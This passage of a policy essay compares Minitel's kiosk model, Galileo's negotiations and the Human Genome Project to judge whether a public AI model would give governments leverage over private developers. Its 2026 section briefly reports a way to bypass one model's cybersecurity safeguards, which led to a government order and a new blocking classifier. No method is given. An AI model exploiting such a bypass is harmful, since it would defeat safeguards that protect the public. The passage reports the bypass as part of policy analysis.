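| 1983 | 120,000 | 142 | Not known | Not known |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | Not known | 52 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 14.5 million | 90 million |
| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 17 million | 83 million |
| 2000 | 5.1 million | 16,501 | Not known | 65 million |

Even in 1993, the peak year, the average user spent only about six hours on these services. Users paid 6.6 billion francs for them in 1995, and France Télécom shared the money with the companies that provided them.

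Lemaire's *Le Minitel* puts the total investment at about 20 billion francs (just over €3 billion), including 7 billion for the terminals, and reports France Télécom's claim to have recovered it in ten years. That claim looks optimistic, since Technics History dates the first annual profit to 1989, and the OECD's figures for France Télécom's own revenue from the services between 1990 and 1997 add up to about 22 billion francs before running costs. France Télécom probably also counted savings on paper directories and income from extra traffic.

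In 1989 a government inspector reported that Minitel was not breaking even. The minister, Paul Quilès, replied that it had added about 5 billion francs to the economy in 1988. His total included the terminal makers' extra revenue, much of which came from the state.

### Why people dispute that Minitel failed

Minitel succeeded at attracting users. In 1990, the two largest American online services had just over a million subscribers combined. As late as 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households bought something over the internet, even though the United States had more than four times as many people as France.

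Mailland and Driscoll defend Minitel against people in Silicon Valley who treat it as proof that governments should not run online systems. They call it "a public platform for private innovation" and point out that small companies could start a service without collecting payments themselves. According to the OECD, launching an information service could cost as little as 100,000 francs. A company that the state excluded could sue, whereas private American networks could drop a service at will.

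Minitel did much worse as industrial policy. Nora and Minc had hoped to strengthen French computer makers, but most companies ran their services on American machines because the national champion, Bull, did not supply the Unix computers they wanted. Exports were tiny. OECD figures show that foreign callers spent about 231,000 hours on Minitel services in 1994, or 0.3% of French use, and that all access through the internet came to only 1.5%. France Télécom tried to sell the system in Belgium, Ireland and San Francisco, but nobody there paid to give users free terminals.

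The more serious charge is that Minitel delayed French use of the internet. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned in August 1997 that it could hold back newer technologies, and OECD figures partly support him. Between 1990 and 1995, the share of homes with a personal computer rose from 15% to 25.5% in the United States, but only from 11% to 14.3% in France. Yet home computers were slightly less common in Italy and Spain than in France in 1995, and neither country had anything like Minitel, so Minitel can't fully explain France's lag.

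French companies had a reason to delay moving to the internet. In a 1997 France Télécom survey, 62% of companies offering Minitel services did not expect to earn money on the internet, although 75% had a website or planned one. *Technological national learning in France* attributes the delay to the country's early lead in electronic commerce and rejects the common view that France Télécom's monopoly caused it. Either way, people were slow to leave Minitel partly because it still met their needs. The delay was probably real but lasted only a few years, since French households began to catch up around 1999.

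### Private services behind a public gateway

The DGT ran Minitel's network and directory and left nearly everything else to private companies, whereas Britain's telephone authority kept all of Prestel's pages on its own computer. Each Minitel company, called a "publisher", was legally responsible for its content and could use any machine whose output followed the DGT's guidelines. A bank could therefore offer online services without building a network or relying on the state to know how to run them.

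The DGT kept control of the gateway, which gave it a say in who could offer a service. Anyone with a telephone line could use Minitel, but the state had to approve each server before it could join. Minitel also used a non-standard version of its network protocol that stopped private servers from connecting directly to one another, so all their traffic had to pass through Transpac.

The DGT also controlled billing and prices. In 1984 it introduced the kiosk, a system that charged users by the minute through their telephone bills. On a typical rate of 60 francs an hour, the publisher received 40 francs and the DGT kept 20. Each access number had fixed rates, from 21.90 francs an hour for the cheapest consumer services to 543.40 francs for some professional databases. A publisher could choose among the numbers open to it but could not set its own price.

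The state's control over billing probably mattered more than its control over the connection. A Minitel terminal could dial almost any computer over an ordinary telephone line, so a company could reach its customers without the kiosk. Few people connected this way, because the company would have needed another means of charging them.

Newspapers had a large influence on who got in, so a power that the state had kept for itself partly served an established industry. The newspapers feared losing readers and advertising to the new medium, and lobbied until the government reserved the main consumer kiosk for the press. Entrepreneurs responded by printing fake newspapers, which Mailland and Driscoll call the "ghost press", to get the necessary registration number. The DGT usually connected them anyway and took its third of their income. According to the minister's answer in Godfrain's *Minitel*,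 by June 1990 a national commission wanted publishers to have held their number for two years, to keep out titles that existed only to qualify.

Charging by the minute also affected the services themselves, because a slow service earned more than a quick one unless customers gave up on it. The OECD suggests that the DGT's failure to develop email, later the internet's most popular use, protected the income it earned from letters and telephone calls.

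Users could limit the DGT's control too. In late 1984, DGT engineers made terminals store the last page a person had visited. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, people returned about 3,000 terminals, and the DGT soon removed the feature.

### How France Télécom handled adult services

Sexual chat services made up almost half of consumer use in 1987, at nearly 2 million hours a month. The government had tolerated them for years. Then opposition politicians and the press attacked them, many employers blocked the 3615 number on office terminals, and kiosk use fell by about 10%.

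The law gave officials little to work with. Publishers had to declare a service to the public prosecutor and the broadcasting regulator but did not need a licence, as the government explained to the Assemblée nationale. France Télécom therefore used its contracts. Jonemann's *Minitel*, a parliamentary question from November 1988, drew a detailed account from the minister:

1. France Télécom wrote a new kiosk contract that required publishers to monitor the public parts of their service, identify themselves to users and follow rules on advertising.
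2. Early in 1988 it cancelled all 3,500 existing contracts and offered the new one. By the end of August the holders of 1,000 had not renewed, though some of those services may already have been inactive.
3. It checked the remaining publishers and sent about 500 formal warnings.
4. If a publisher ignored its warning, France Télécom took the case to an advisory committee.

The committee had about 15 members from the press, service companies and users' associations, according to Histel France's *Les sages du Minitel* (2025), a January 1990 article from France Télécom's own magazine. France Télécom had to consult the committee before ending a contract for a breach, but did not have to follow its advice. The publisher could then go to an administrative court. The committee's secretary, Denis Delaunay, said that about 5% of services caused problems and that publishers ignored fewer than one warning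 in ten. He was not a neutral source, but the figures are plausible because publishers depended on the kiosk for their income.

Prosecutors had less success. In July 1989 the Paris appeal court acquitted five directors of adult chat services. The law did not make them automatically responsible for indecent messages on their services, and complicity was very hard to prove. Answering Pinte's *Minitel*, the justice minister said he wanted a new law alongside strict enforcement of the contracts. Neither could cover private messages between two users, which had the same protection as letters.

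France Télécom's share of the revenue gave it a conflict of interest. In 1989 Parliament put a 30% tax on pornographic services. Godfrain (1990) asked in *Minitel* whether France Télécom's income from them would also be taxed, and the minister replied that the law applied only to the service providers. In 1992 a court ordered France Télécom to disconnect two services that it had already warned but left running, although it had recently disconnected several others on the committee's advice. A later question by Godfrain, also titled *Minitel*, records the court order and the earlier disconnections.

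The new contracts changed publishers' behaviour more than users' preferences. Between 1988 and 1992, chat services fell from 19% to 15% of all Minitel use. But total use was growing, and the OECD's figures imply that time spent on chat rose from about 14 million to 17 million hours a year. That was still below the 1987 rate of around 24 million, so the scandal and the clean-up may have had a large effect at first.

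### Cyclades, Transpac and the internet

The French state could discipline publishers because all their traffic passed through its gateway. The internet has no such gateway. Some of the ideas behind the internet came from a French project that the government abandoned.

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Louis Pouzin began building a research network called Cyclades at IRIA, the state computing institute. Cyclades cut each message into packets, called datagrams, which travelled separately. The network did not guarantee that they would all arrive, or arrive in order, so the computers at each end put them back in sequence and requested any that were missing.

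Transpac also sent data in packets, but it used virtual circuits. The network set up a path before any data moved, kept the packets in order and handled their delivery. This suited a telephone authority, which was used to guaranteeing a connection, measuring it and charging for it. French engineers helped write virtual circuits into X.25, a standard that the world's telephone authorities adopted in 1976. The French government backed Transpac and stopped funding Cyclades in the late 1970s.

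Pouzin's datagrams had more influence abroad. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, who later planned DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, drew on them when they designed TCP/IP, the basic rules of the internet. TCP/IP requires very little of the networks that carry the data, so almost any network could join, and a new service did not need a telephone authority's approval. European authorities and governments spent much of the 1980s promoting X.25 and the related OSI standards. Meanwhile, TCP/IP spread through universities with the Unix operating system, and by the mid-1990s it had become the dominant standard.

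The OECD blames Minitel's technical decline on its commitment to a standard that never faced competition. Governments had also helped to create TCP/IP, so the OECD concludes that what matters is whether competitors can use a standard freely, whoever writes it. X.25 was an open international standard in its basic form, but Minitel's version was closed because the kiosk could work only if every connection passed through the DGT's network. This restriction made billing and discipline possible, but it also made the system harder to extend.

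The free terminals also made the system expensive to change. They displayed 24 rows of 40 characters, with no photographs or sound, and France Télécom could not improve them much without replacing millions of machines.

France might not have led the internet even if it had kept Cyclades. Pouzin's team had a research network but no plan or budget for reaching households, while the DGT had both. Still, the government chose the design that gave its telephone authority more control, and the rest of the world eventually adopted the Cyclades design.

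### When users leave, control goes with them

A simple inequality shows how France Télécom's power depended on its users. Suppose a publisher earns R a year through the kiosk, and could recover A of that elsewhere if France Télécom disconnected it. The publisher will obey a rule that costs it C a year only if

C < R − A

In 2000 France Télécom paid 2.9 billion francs to 5,820 publishers, an average of about 500,000 francs each. If we ignore running costs, a publisher with no alternative would have accepted rules that cost it almost that much. A publisher that could have replaced 400,000 francs of that income with a website would have accepted rules costing only up to 100,000 francs. France Télécom's payments (R) were also falling by about 12% a year, while the income publishers could earn elsewhere (A) was growing.

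France tried to regulate the internet as it had regulated Minitel. Thorel (1996) describes an amendment, introduced by the telecommunications minister François Fillon, that would have protected internet providers from liability for content if they followed recommendations from the body that regulated Minitel services. The Constitutional Council struck it down in July 1996 because Parliament had not set clear enough limits on that body's power. Even if the amendment had survived, it would have applied only to providers in France. Foreign website publishers, unlike Minitel services, did not depend on a kiosk contract that could be withdrawn.

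France Télécom closed Minitel on 30 June 2012. According to the government's answer in Kossowski's *Minitel*, the service closed because its X.25 technology was obsolete, it was difficult to maintain and it was steadily losing users. About 800,000 terminals remained, many of them with older people who did not want a computer.

### Would a public AI model give similar control?

Under the earlier test, applying an old lesson to AI requires checking whether the mechanism operated in the old case, whether frontier AI has it too, and whether successful programmes also showed it. The mechanism clearly operated in Minitel, where France Télécom rewrote 3,500 contracts in eight months and most publishers accepted the new terms.

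Public frontier AI would give a state only part of the control that Minitel gave France. A public developer that keeps its weights private would control its model more closely than France Télécom ever controlled a chat service, because it could set the price and the rules itself and withdraw a faulty version within hours.

But the DGT had a monopoly on telephone lines, and its users waited about ten years for a better network. Someone who dislikes the rules of a public AI model can open an American one in another browser tab. The inequality also applies to users if R is the public model's value to a person and A is the value of the best alternative. When a foreign model is better and costs no more, R − A is negative, and the public developer will lose that user even if it imposes no rules.

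A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the control it has left. A licence can still forbid some uses, and large companies will probably obey it, but the developer can't disconnect those who don't, as France Télécom could. EUROPA and Apertus therefore offer their governments much less control than a closed Korean frontier model would. A public developer could publish the weights and also run its own version, but its rules for that version would bind only the people who chose to use it.

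Not every successful system has given its sponsor this kind of control. Mailland and Driscoll compare the kiosk to Apple's App Store, where Apple also approves services, collects payments and keeps a share. In Japan, the mobile operator DoCoMo built its popular i-mode service largely on lessons from Minitel, according to the French government's answer to Mexandeau. Apple and DoCoMo both had real power over the businesses that needed their customers. The internet was an even greater success, and the American government paid for much of its early development. But it spread partly because nobody needed the government's permission to use it, so the government never had a gateway like France's.

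France Télécom had power over private publishers because they reached paying customers through its gateway. Running the directory added to that power only by helping to attract those customers. A public AI model is more like the directory, because it is one service among many. The nearest equivalent of the kiosk would be a public access point through which people used and paid for models from several developers. None of the public projects of 2026 works that way, so Minitel offers little support for the hope that they will give governments influence over private and foreign developers.

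### A model required throughout public services

Supporters of a public model can answer that a government could require every ministry, school and hospital to use it, and ban the alternatives for official work, rather than wait for people to choose it. This would reduce A in the inequality to almost nothing. France's public sector employs more than five million people, so the state would decide how a large part of the country used AI. It could test the model on real tasks, record its failures and correct them everywhere at once.

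The French government required people to use Minitel for some administrative tasks, including university registration, and Mailland and Driscoll think these public services encouraged adoption. The requirement did not keep people on Minitel for everything else once the internet was available.

Bans on other tools would also be hard to enforce. Employees who used Minitel for work also visited chat rooms on the same terminals, and the telephone bill did not show which services they had called. Civil servants who think the official model is worse than a commercial one may use the commercial one on their own phones. The government would then have less control over sensitive information than if it had approved a good private model.

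A requirement can also outlast the technology. Minitel traffic began falling after 1993, but universal telephone service rules still obliged France Télécom to offer X.25 connections until December 2009. An AI developer can avoid this problem more easily because it can update a model on its own servers without replacing millions of terminals. But it still needs money to train the next model, and it has less reason to do so quickly if its customers cannot leave.

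Relying on one system is risky in itself. In June 1985 heavy Minitel use exposed a software fault and disrupted Transpac, the network that carried it, for about two weeks. The disruption also affected businesses that used the network for other things, and the operator later separated their traffic from Minitel's. If tax offices, courts and hospitals all used the same AI model, one hidden fault could affect them all, and staff might take longer to notice it than a dead connection.

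This is still the best case for a public model as a source of control, particularly if the model is good enough that staff would choose it without being told to. A government could reduce the risks by keeping a second model ready and letting offices switch when the official one fails agreed tests. That would slightly weaken the government's control over those offices, but the public developer would know it could lose them as customers.

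## Whether a public model would give governments influence over other developers

None of the public AI projects of 2026 would control a gateway like Minitel's, so a government would need some other way to use its model to influence OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer. An excellent public model would be useful to the country that built it, but if every other developer carried on as before, it would not have given the government any influence over how they develop AI.

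Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, makes a similar distinction. He asks whether a state can still "switch providers, impose conditions" and help write international rules. He thinks states can do these things without building every part of the technology themselves.

### Four possible sources of leverage

A public lab could give regulators technical knowledge. Officials who have trained large models can judge developers' claims about matters such as how long a test needs or whether anyone could have foreseen a failure, which other officials have to take on trust. But that knowledge may not reach the regulator, because the lab's engineers will be busy building models and private developers will not want to show their secrets to a competitor's staff. Governments can also hire people with this experience directly, as the British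 and American AI safety institutes have done.

A public model could also give a government an alternative to private developers. A government can threaten to drop a developer that refuses its terms only if it has something else to use, and it needs a substitute if a foreign state cuts off access. This argument holds only if the public model would be better than the other substitutes, including open-weight models and those of rival American companies, which would be hard for a new lab to achieve.

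A public developer could show how much safe practice costs. This resembles yardstick competition, in which a regulator who cannot see a firm's true costs judges them by those of similar firms. If private labs said that three months of outside testing would ruin them, a public lab could do the testing and publish what it spent. But much of the cost to a private lab is the revenue it loses when customers switch to a faster rival during those months, which a public lab can't measure if it doesn't compete for customers.

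The last source of influence is a place in international negotiations. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, subtitled "The EU's seat at the table", argues that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI safe. It assumes that a government gets into negotiations by owning a strong model. A large market or control over chip supplies might achieve this more cheaply, and a government that takes part still has to offer the others something.

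The failures that critics cite can't show how much leverage a successful project brings. Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system and the Human Genome Project both eventually did what their sponsors wanted. Examples chosen for their success tend to overstate the leverage a government can expect, so these two are best treated as a rough upper limit.

### How Galileo changed American policy

In the 1990s European civilians relied mainly on GPS, the US military's satellite navigation system. The military deliberately made the civilian signal less precise than its own, a practice called selective availability. European governments planned Galileo to end their dependence on GPS. According to *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), a study for a Washington think tank, Chirac said that without Galileo Europe would become an "American vassal".

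The first change came in May 2000, when the White House ended selective availability. President Clinton had promised in 1996 to do so by 2006, so Galileo can't have caused the decision. But Lewis thinks Galileo helped bring the date forward, because officials feared that a degraded signal gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. Commercial users had also been asking for the change.

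Europe went ahead anyway, and a dispute followed over radio frequencies. The United States was planning a new military signal called M-code. Its forces wanted to be able to jam civilian navigation signals in wartime while still using their own. Europe planned to transmit on some of the same frequencies, so jamming Galileo would have meant jamming M-code too. In December 2001 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, objected in a letter to the defence ministers of all 15 EU members.

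American officials first argued that a modernised GPS made Galileo unnecessary, then that Galileo should be part of GPS. Formal talks began in 2002, and in 2003 the Americans accepted that Europe would build a separate system and that the two should be compatible. That November, the European side offered a form of its encrypted government signal that avoided M-code, according to Aviation Today's *U.S. Galileo Counter-Offer* (2004). The *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2004) shows that by 25 February 2004 the two sides had agreed on a common basic structure for their civilian signals. They signed the full agreement on 26 June, AFP's *US, EU sign agreement on satellites* (2004) reported.

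Under the deal, Europe kept its signals from overlapping M-code, the American military GPS signal, and the United States agreed to use the European signal structure for future civilian GPS. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, told Silicon Semiconductor that the deal created "the world standard of radio-navigation by satellite". A writer in The Space Review called it "an almost total victory for the Bush administration", because the overlap would have given France something like a veto over American military operations. Both descriptions are fair, because Europe gained influence over civilian GPS by giving up a much more threatening influence over the American military.

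Galileo caused this second change, since without a European system the two sides would have had nothing to make compatible. They signed 18 months before Europe launched its first Galileo test satellite, on 28 December 2005, and Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016. A consultants' study had forecast that a private operator would be making money within three years of the start of service, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the cost. A programme can therefore miss its economic forecasts badly and still change what a foreign government does.

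### What Europe had to bargain with

Part of Europe's influence came from engineers. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, an account by one of the European negotiators, describes years of argument over how much Galileo and GPS would interfere with each other. The two sides negotiated a limit of 0.1 decibels on the loss of signal quality. At one stage their estimates differed by up to 0.3 decibels because they used different mathematical conventions, a discrepancy that diplomats could not have resolved without engineers.

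The Europeans then designed a better civilian signal, which reduced a typical tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6. In 2005 they invited American engineers to Munich for an informal meeting planned to last a week, and the Americans agreed to adopt the new signal after the first day. The negotiator is describing his own team's success, but Agence Europe (2007) also reported that both governments had adopted the signal. This is good evidence that technical knowledge can bring influence over a much stronger partner, at least when the partner also gains from the better design.

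The rest of Europe's influence came from the frequency overlap, which has no obvious equivalent in AI because a European model would not stop an American one from working. The closest equivalent would be a European frontier model with open weights. If the United States tried to keep a dangerous ability away from its enemies, a freely available model with the same ability would defeat the attempt, so American officials would have a strong reason to negotiate over what Europe published. But publishing such a model would endanger everyone, including Europe. Europe would also need a model at the frontier, because weaker models are already free to download.

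Also, the US government owned GPS and could agree to change it, but an American president cannot redesign Anthropic's next model as easily. Engineers expected to use the GPS signal for decades, which made four years of talks worthwhile, whereas an agreement on how to test one generation of AI models could be out of date before it is signed.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project was an international public programme, led by the United States and Britain, to read the three billion letters of human DNA. It began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, its leaders agreed that laboratories would put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours and leave them in the public domain. The main funders then made rapid release a condition of their grants.

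In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to its database. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, the charity that funded most of the British part of the public project, doubled its funding. That autumn the American funders brought the completion date forward to 2003 and added a rough draft, which they later moved up to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000. In this case a private company sped up the public project, whereas supporters of a public AI lab hope that a public project will influence private developers.

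Celera never adopted the Bermuda rules, even though the public laboratories had shown that releasing data every day was practical, because its business depended on keeping data back. When it published its results in 2001, it kept the sequence on its own website and limited how much academics could download, although it had used the public project's data itself. Private AI developers could likewise refuse to follow a public lab that showed how to test a model properly, if testing meant launching after a rival.

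The public project had much more influence as an alternative supplier. Few customers would keep paying for a sequence they could soon get free. Celera turned to drug development in 2002 and released its data in 2005. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were already public, which Celera could not restrict. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted about two years at most, until the public laboratories sequenced it too, but they still reduced later research and product development on that gene by 20–30%.

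The project therefore made Celera's rules matter less without changing them. That was good for science, but the same effect could be harmful in AI, where some of a private developer's rules are safeguards. A free public model of equal strength would make it harder for the developer to overcharge, but people could also use it for dangerous requests that the developer refuses, unless the public model had its own safeguards.

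Public alternatives also work better in some industries than others. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites India's Unified Payments Interface, a public system for instant mobile payments that began in 2016 and reduced the country's dependence on dominant payment companies. It also cites GAIA-X, a European cloud project that is "not close to being considered a viable alternative" to Amazon or Microsoft. Frontier AI, like cloud computing, needs enormous investment and has entrenched suppliers.

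### What governments did in 2026 without a public model

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to keep its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards on some of Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to exploit the model,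 according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

In 18 days, a government that owned no frontier model made a leading developer withdraw two models and improve a safeguard. It could do this because the company was within its jurisdiction. The order was a crude response to a problem that Anthropic considered narrow, and the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Staff from a public lab might have reproduced the problem and asked for the classifier without a shutdown, but government testers with access to Fable 5 could have done the same.

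Governments can also influence developers as customers. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the restrictions came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that can lose a company defence business. The Pentagon could do without one supplier because several American companies sell strong models. A public model would have added little to its choice of suppliers.

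In October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had used its ordinary legal powers to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that the company had warned investors it might have to change how it designs its models. A public lab could have helped the agency's lawyers decide which documents to ask for, but they would still have needed those legal powers to obtain them.

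Outside evaluators with access inside private developers can supply much of the knowledge that a public lab is supposed to provide. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. These evaluators can examine the models that regulators worry about, whereas engineers at a public lab would mostly know their own. But Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and a government would need a law to get the same from a reluctant developer. A public developer could help to pass such a law by accepting evaluators on these terms first.

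A public model might have helped the government most with cryptography. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research in which their models were finding weaknesses in codes. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, although they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. With an equally strong model of its own, the agency could have searched for the same weaknesses and estimated how soon others would find them. But it still could only have asked the companies to pause. Its model would also have had to match systems that the companies had not released, which is harder than matching the best model on sale.

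Governments can also influence developers without a public model, by controlling the supply of chips. American export restrictions have limited Chinese developers' computing power for years. Europe has some of this power too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding these machines would be a clumsy way to influence an American AI lab, because it would hurt chipmakers and their customers everywhere. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the American government a say in who can buy them.

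### When a fallback makes a threat believable

Europeans drew a different conclusion from the June order. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE, who said that countries cut off from advanced AI could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for his country to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. European fears about AI are now much easier to believe than the earlier fear that the United States would switch off GPS for Europe. In 2004 Lewis thought there was no chance of that happening, and most Americans found the fear hard to believe.

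A substitute also affects whether a government can enforce its own rules. It has a reason to ban a foreign model that breaks them if

H > V − B

where H is the harm it expects from the model, V is what the model is worth to the country, and B is what the best substitute is worth. A developer that knows V − B is large will not take the threat of a ban seriously.

Suppose an American model is worth €20 billion a year to a country, and the best open-weight model would provide €12 billion of that. A ban would cost €8 billion. If a public model would provide €14 billion, the cost falls to €6 billion, so the public model makes a difference only in disputes where the expected harm is between €6 billion and €8 billion. If developers stopped publishing open weights and the remaining substitutes were worth just €2 billion, the public model would reduce the cost of a ban from €18 billion to €6 billion,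 which would make it very valuable as insurance.

B also depends on whom the dispute is with. A government in a dispute with one American company can turn to that company's rivals, so a public model adds almost nothing. If the dispute is with the American government, all of those companies could become unavailable on the same day. An alternative supplier would therefore mostly help a government resist Washington, and would do much less to help it discipline a careless developer. A ban could also lead to American tariffs, which a public model would not prevent.

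*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by an independent group of experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as essential. It considers both building a European model and securing guaranteed access to foreign ones, but concentrates on the second because a successful European project would be so expensive. A guarantee would cost less, but Europe would need some way to make a foreign government keep it.

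### Governments that own a developer and write the rules

A government with its own developer may regulate it leniently, as public bodies often do with facilities they own, or write rules that hurt its rivals. The best evidence from AI is the argument over the EU's AI Act in 2023. That November, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on. They wanted codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France had Mistral, in which its public investment bank had a small stake, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies had lobbied for lighter rules, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral.

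The three governments did not get the law they wanted. The final version contains binding duties, though the strictest apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that none of the models Mistral had released by then exceeded. The episode suggests but doesn't prove that governments with a domestic developer argue for weaker rules, since Italy had no comparable company and lighter rules would also have helped American developers. Nor is the episode an example of a government using the law to harm a foreign rival.

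Galileo is a clearer warning of that second danger. American officials worried that the EU would require airliners to use Galileo's paid signal, or withhold the information that American firms needed to make receivers. Lewis thought the temptation would grow if the operator ran short of money. The negotiators dealt with this by agreeing not to discriminate in trade. The founders of a public AI lab could similarly promise to use the same tests and outside evaluators for their own model as for everyone else's. Without that promise, a foreign developer could dismiss a reasonable safety demand as protectionism.

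Governments face a version of this conflict even when they own no AI developer. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders heard from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. Mensch has expertise that few politicians can match, but their decisions could help or harm his company. A public lab could offer advice without answering to shareholders, but its director would still have an interest in protecting its budget.

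### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen tried to influence the leading AI labs, none of which are in the EU. In her annual State of the Union speech she said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most from it, and called for Europe to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission treated European AI as essential to independence. Eleven weeks after the speech the Commission helped to launch EFAI, so it had not given up on building models.

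Her main proposal was only to invite the leading labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also proposes working with allied countries to evaluate models and give early warning of dangers.

Most leading AI developers are outside Europe, as sceptical members of the European Parliament pointed out, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This limits the EU's power less than it seems to, because those developers want European customers. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) notes that Amodei had just asked for outside evaluators and for permission under competition law to coordinate on safety, and that much of this had been European law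 since August 2025. Even without a public model, the Commission could tell the labs what kind of agreement to slow down would be legal, because it enforces EU competition law.

Other criticisms in Soares and Jahangir's article concern what Europe would do if talking failed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said Brussels lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems and a credible plan for a system that humans could not control. Building a public model would help with evaluation by training people who could do it. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, argued that Europe needs technical depth, though it doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models. Europe could set red lines now, without a public model, because they are a political decision.

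If the labs slow down, it will be hard to attribute the slowdown to von der Leyen. Amodei had called for one before she spoke, and she offered to support what the industry was already doing. There would be better evidence of European influence if a lab accepted a condition it had not proposed, such as delaying a release until an outside tester approved the model.

Six days after the speech, the leaders or ministers of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release and possibly a new international body to check compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign. The United States and China are the two governments with direct power over the leading developers, and a Norwegian or Dutch model would hardly have persuaded them to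 join. Having a domestic AI company does not explain which countries signed. France did not, but Canada did, and it is home to Cohere, which bought Aleph Alpha earlier in the year.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that the United States is developing protections similar to Europe's through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). If she is right, American companies will have less reason to resist the European rules, but Europe could not claim to have caused the change.

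### How far behind a public model can be

How far a public model can trail the frontier and still give a government leverage depends on the source of that leverage. The distances below are rough judgements based on the cases above and on how quickly AI models have been improving.

| Use of the public model | How far behind it can be | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching regulators how developers work | One to two years | Experienced staff can move to the regulator |
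| Judging the newest dangers | Level with unreleased models | Inside access would serve instead |
| Keeping services running after a cutoff | No further than the open-weight models a government trusts | Enough chips to run it at home |
| Bargaining with a foreign developer | A few months | Banks and hospitals would really switch |
| Showing what testing costs | Up to about a year | Similar size and similar risks |
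| Showing that outside audits are practical | Several years | The lab publishes what the auditors find |
| Gaining a place in negotiations | Possibly before the model exists | Other governments expect it to succeed |

A public model meant to keep services running must meet a stricter requirement than supporters usually assume. One that is two years behind the frontier would be a worse fallback than Chinese open-weight models, unless the government distrusts those models. Such distrust may be reasonable for a defence ministry but less so for a town hall summarising letters.

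The Galileo negotiations suggest that a government's influence depends more on what the other side expects it to build than on how far behind it is now. American officials changed their position once they believed Europe would pay for the satellites whatever the United States said. EFAI's first billion is unlikely to convince anyone that Europe will soon have a frontier model, but a guaranteed budget closer to the €35 billion that the Centre for Future Generations proposed might do so.

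EFAI could contribute technical knowledge much sooner. Its founders could lend engineers for a year at a time to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The engineers would see private developers' secrets, so they would need a waiting period before returning to work on a competing model. The lab would therefore lose some of its best people while it was trying to catch up.
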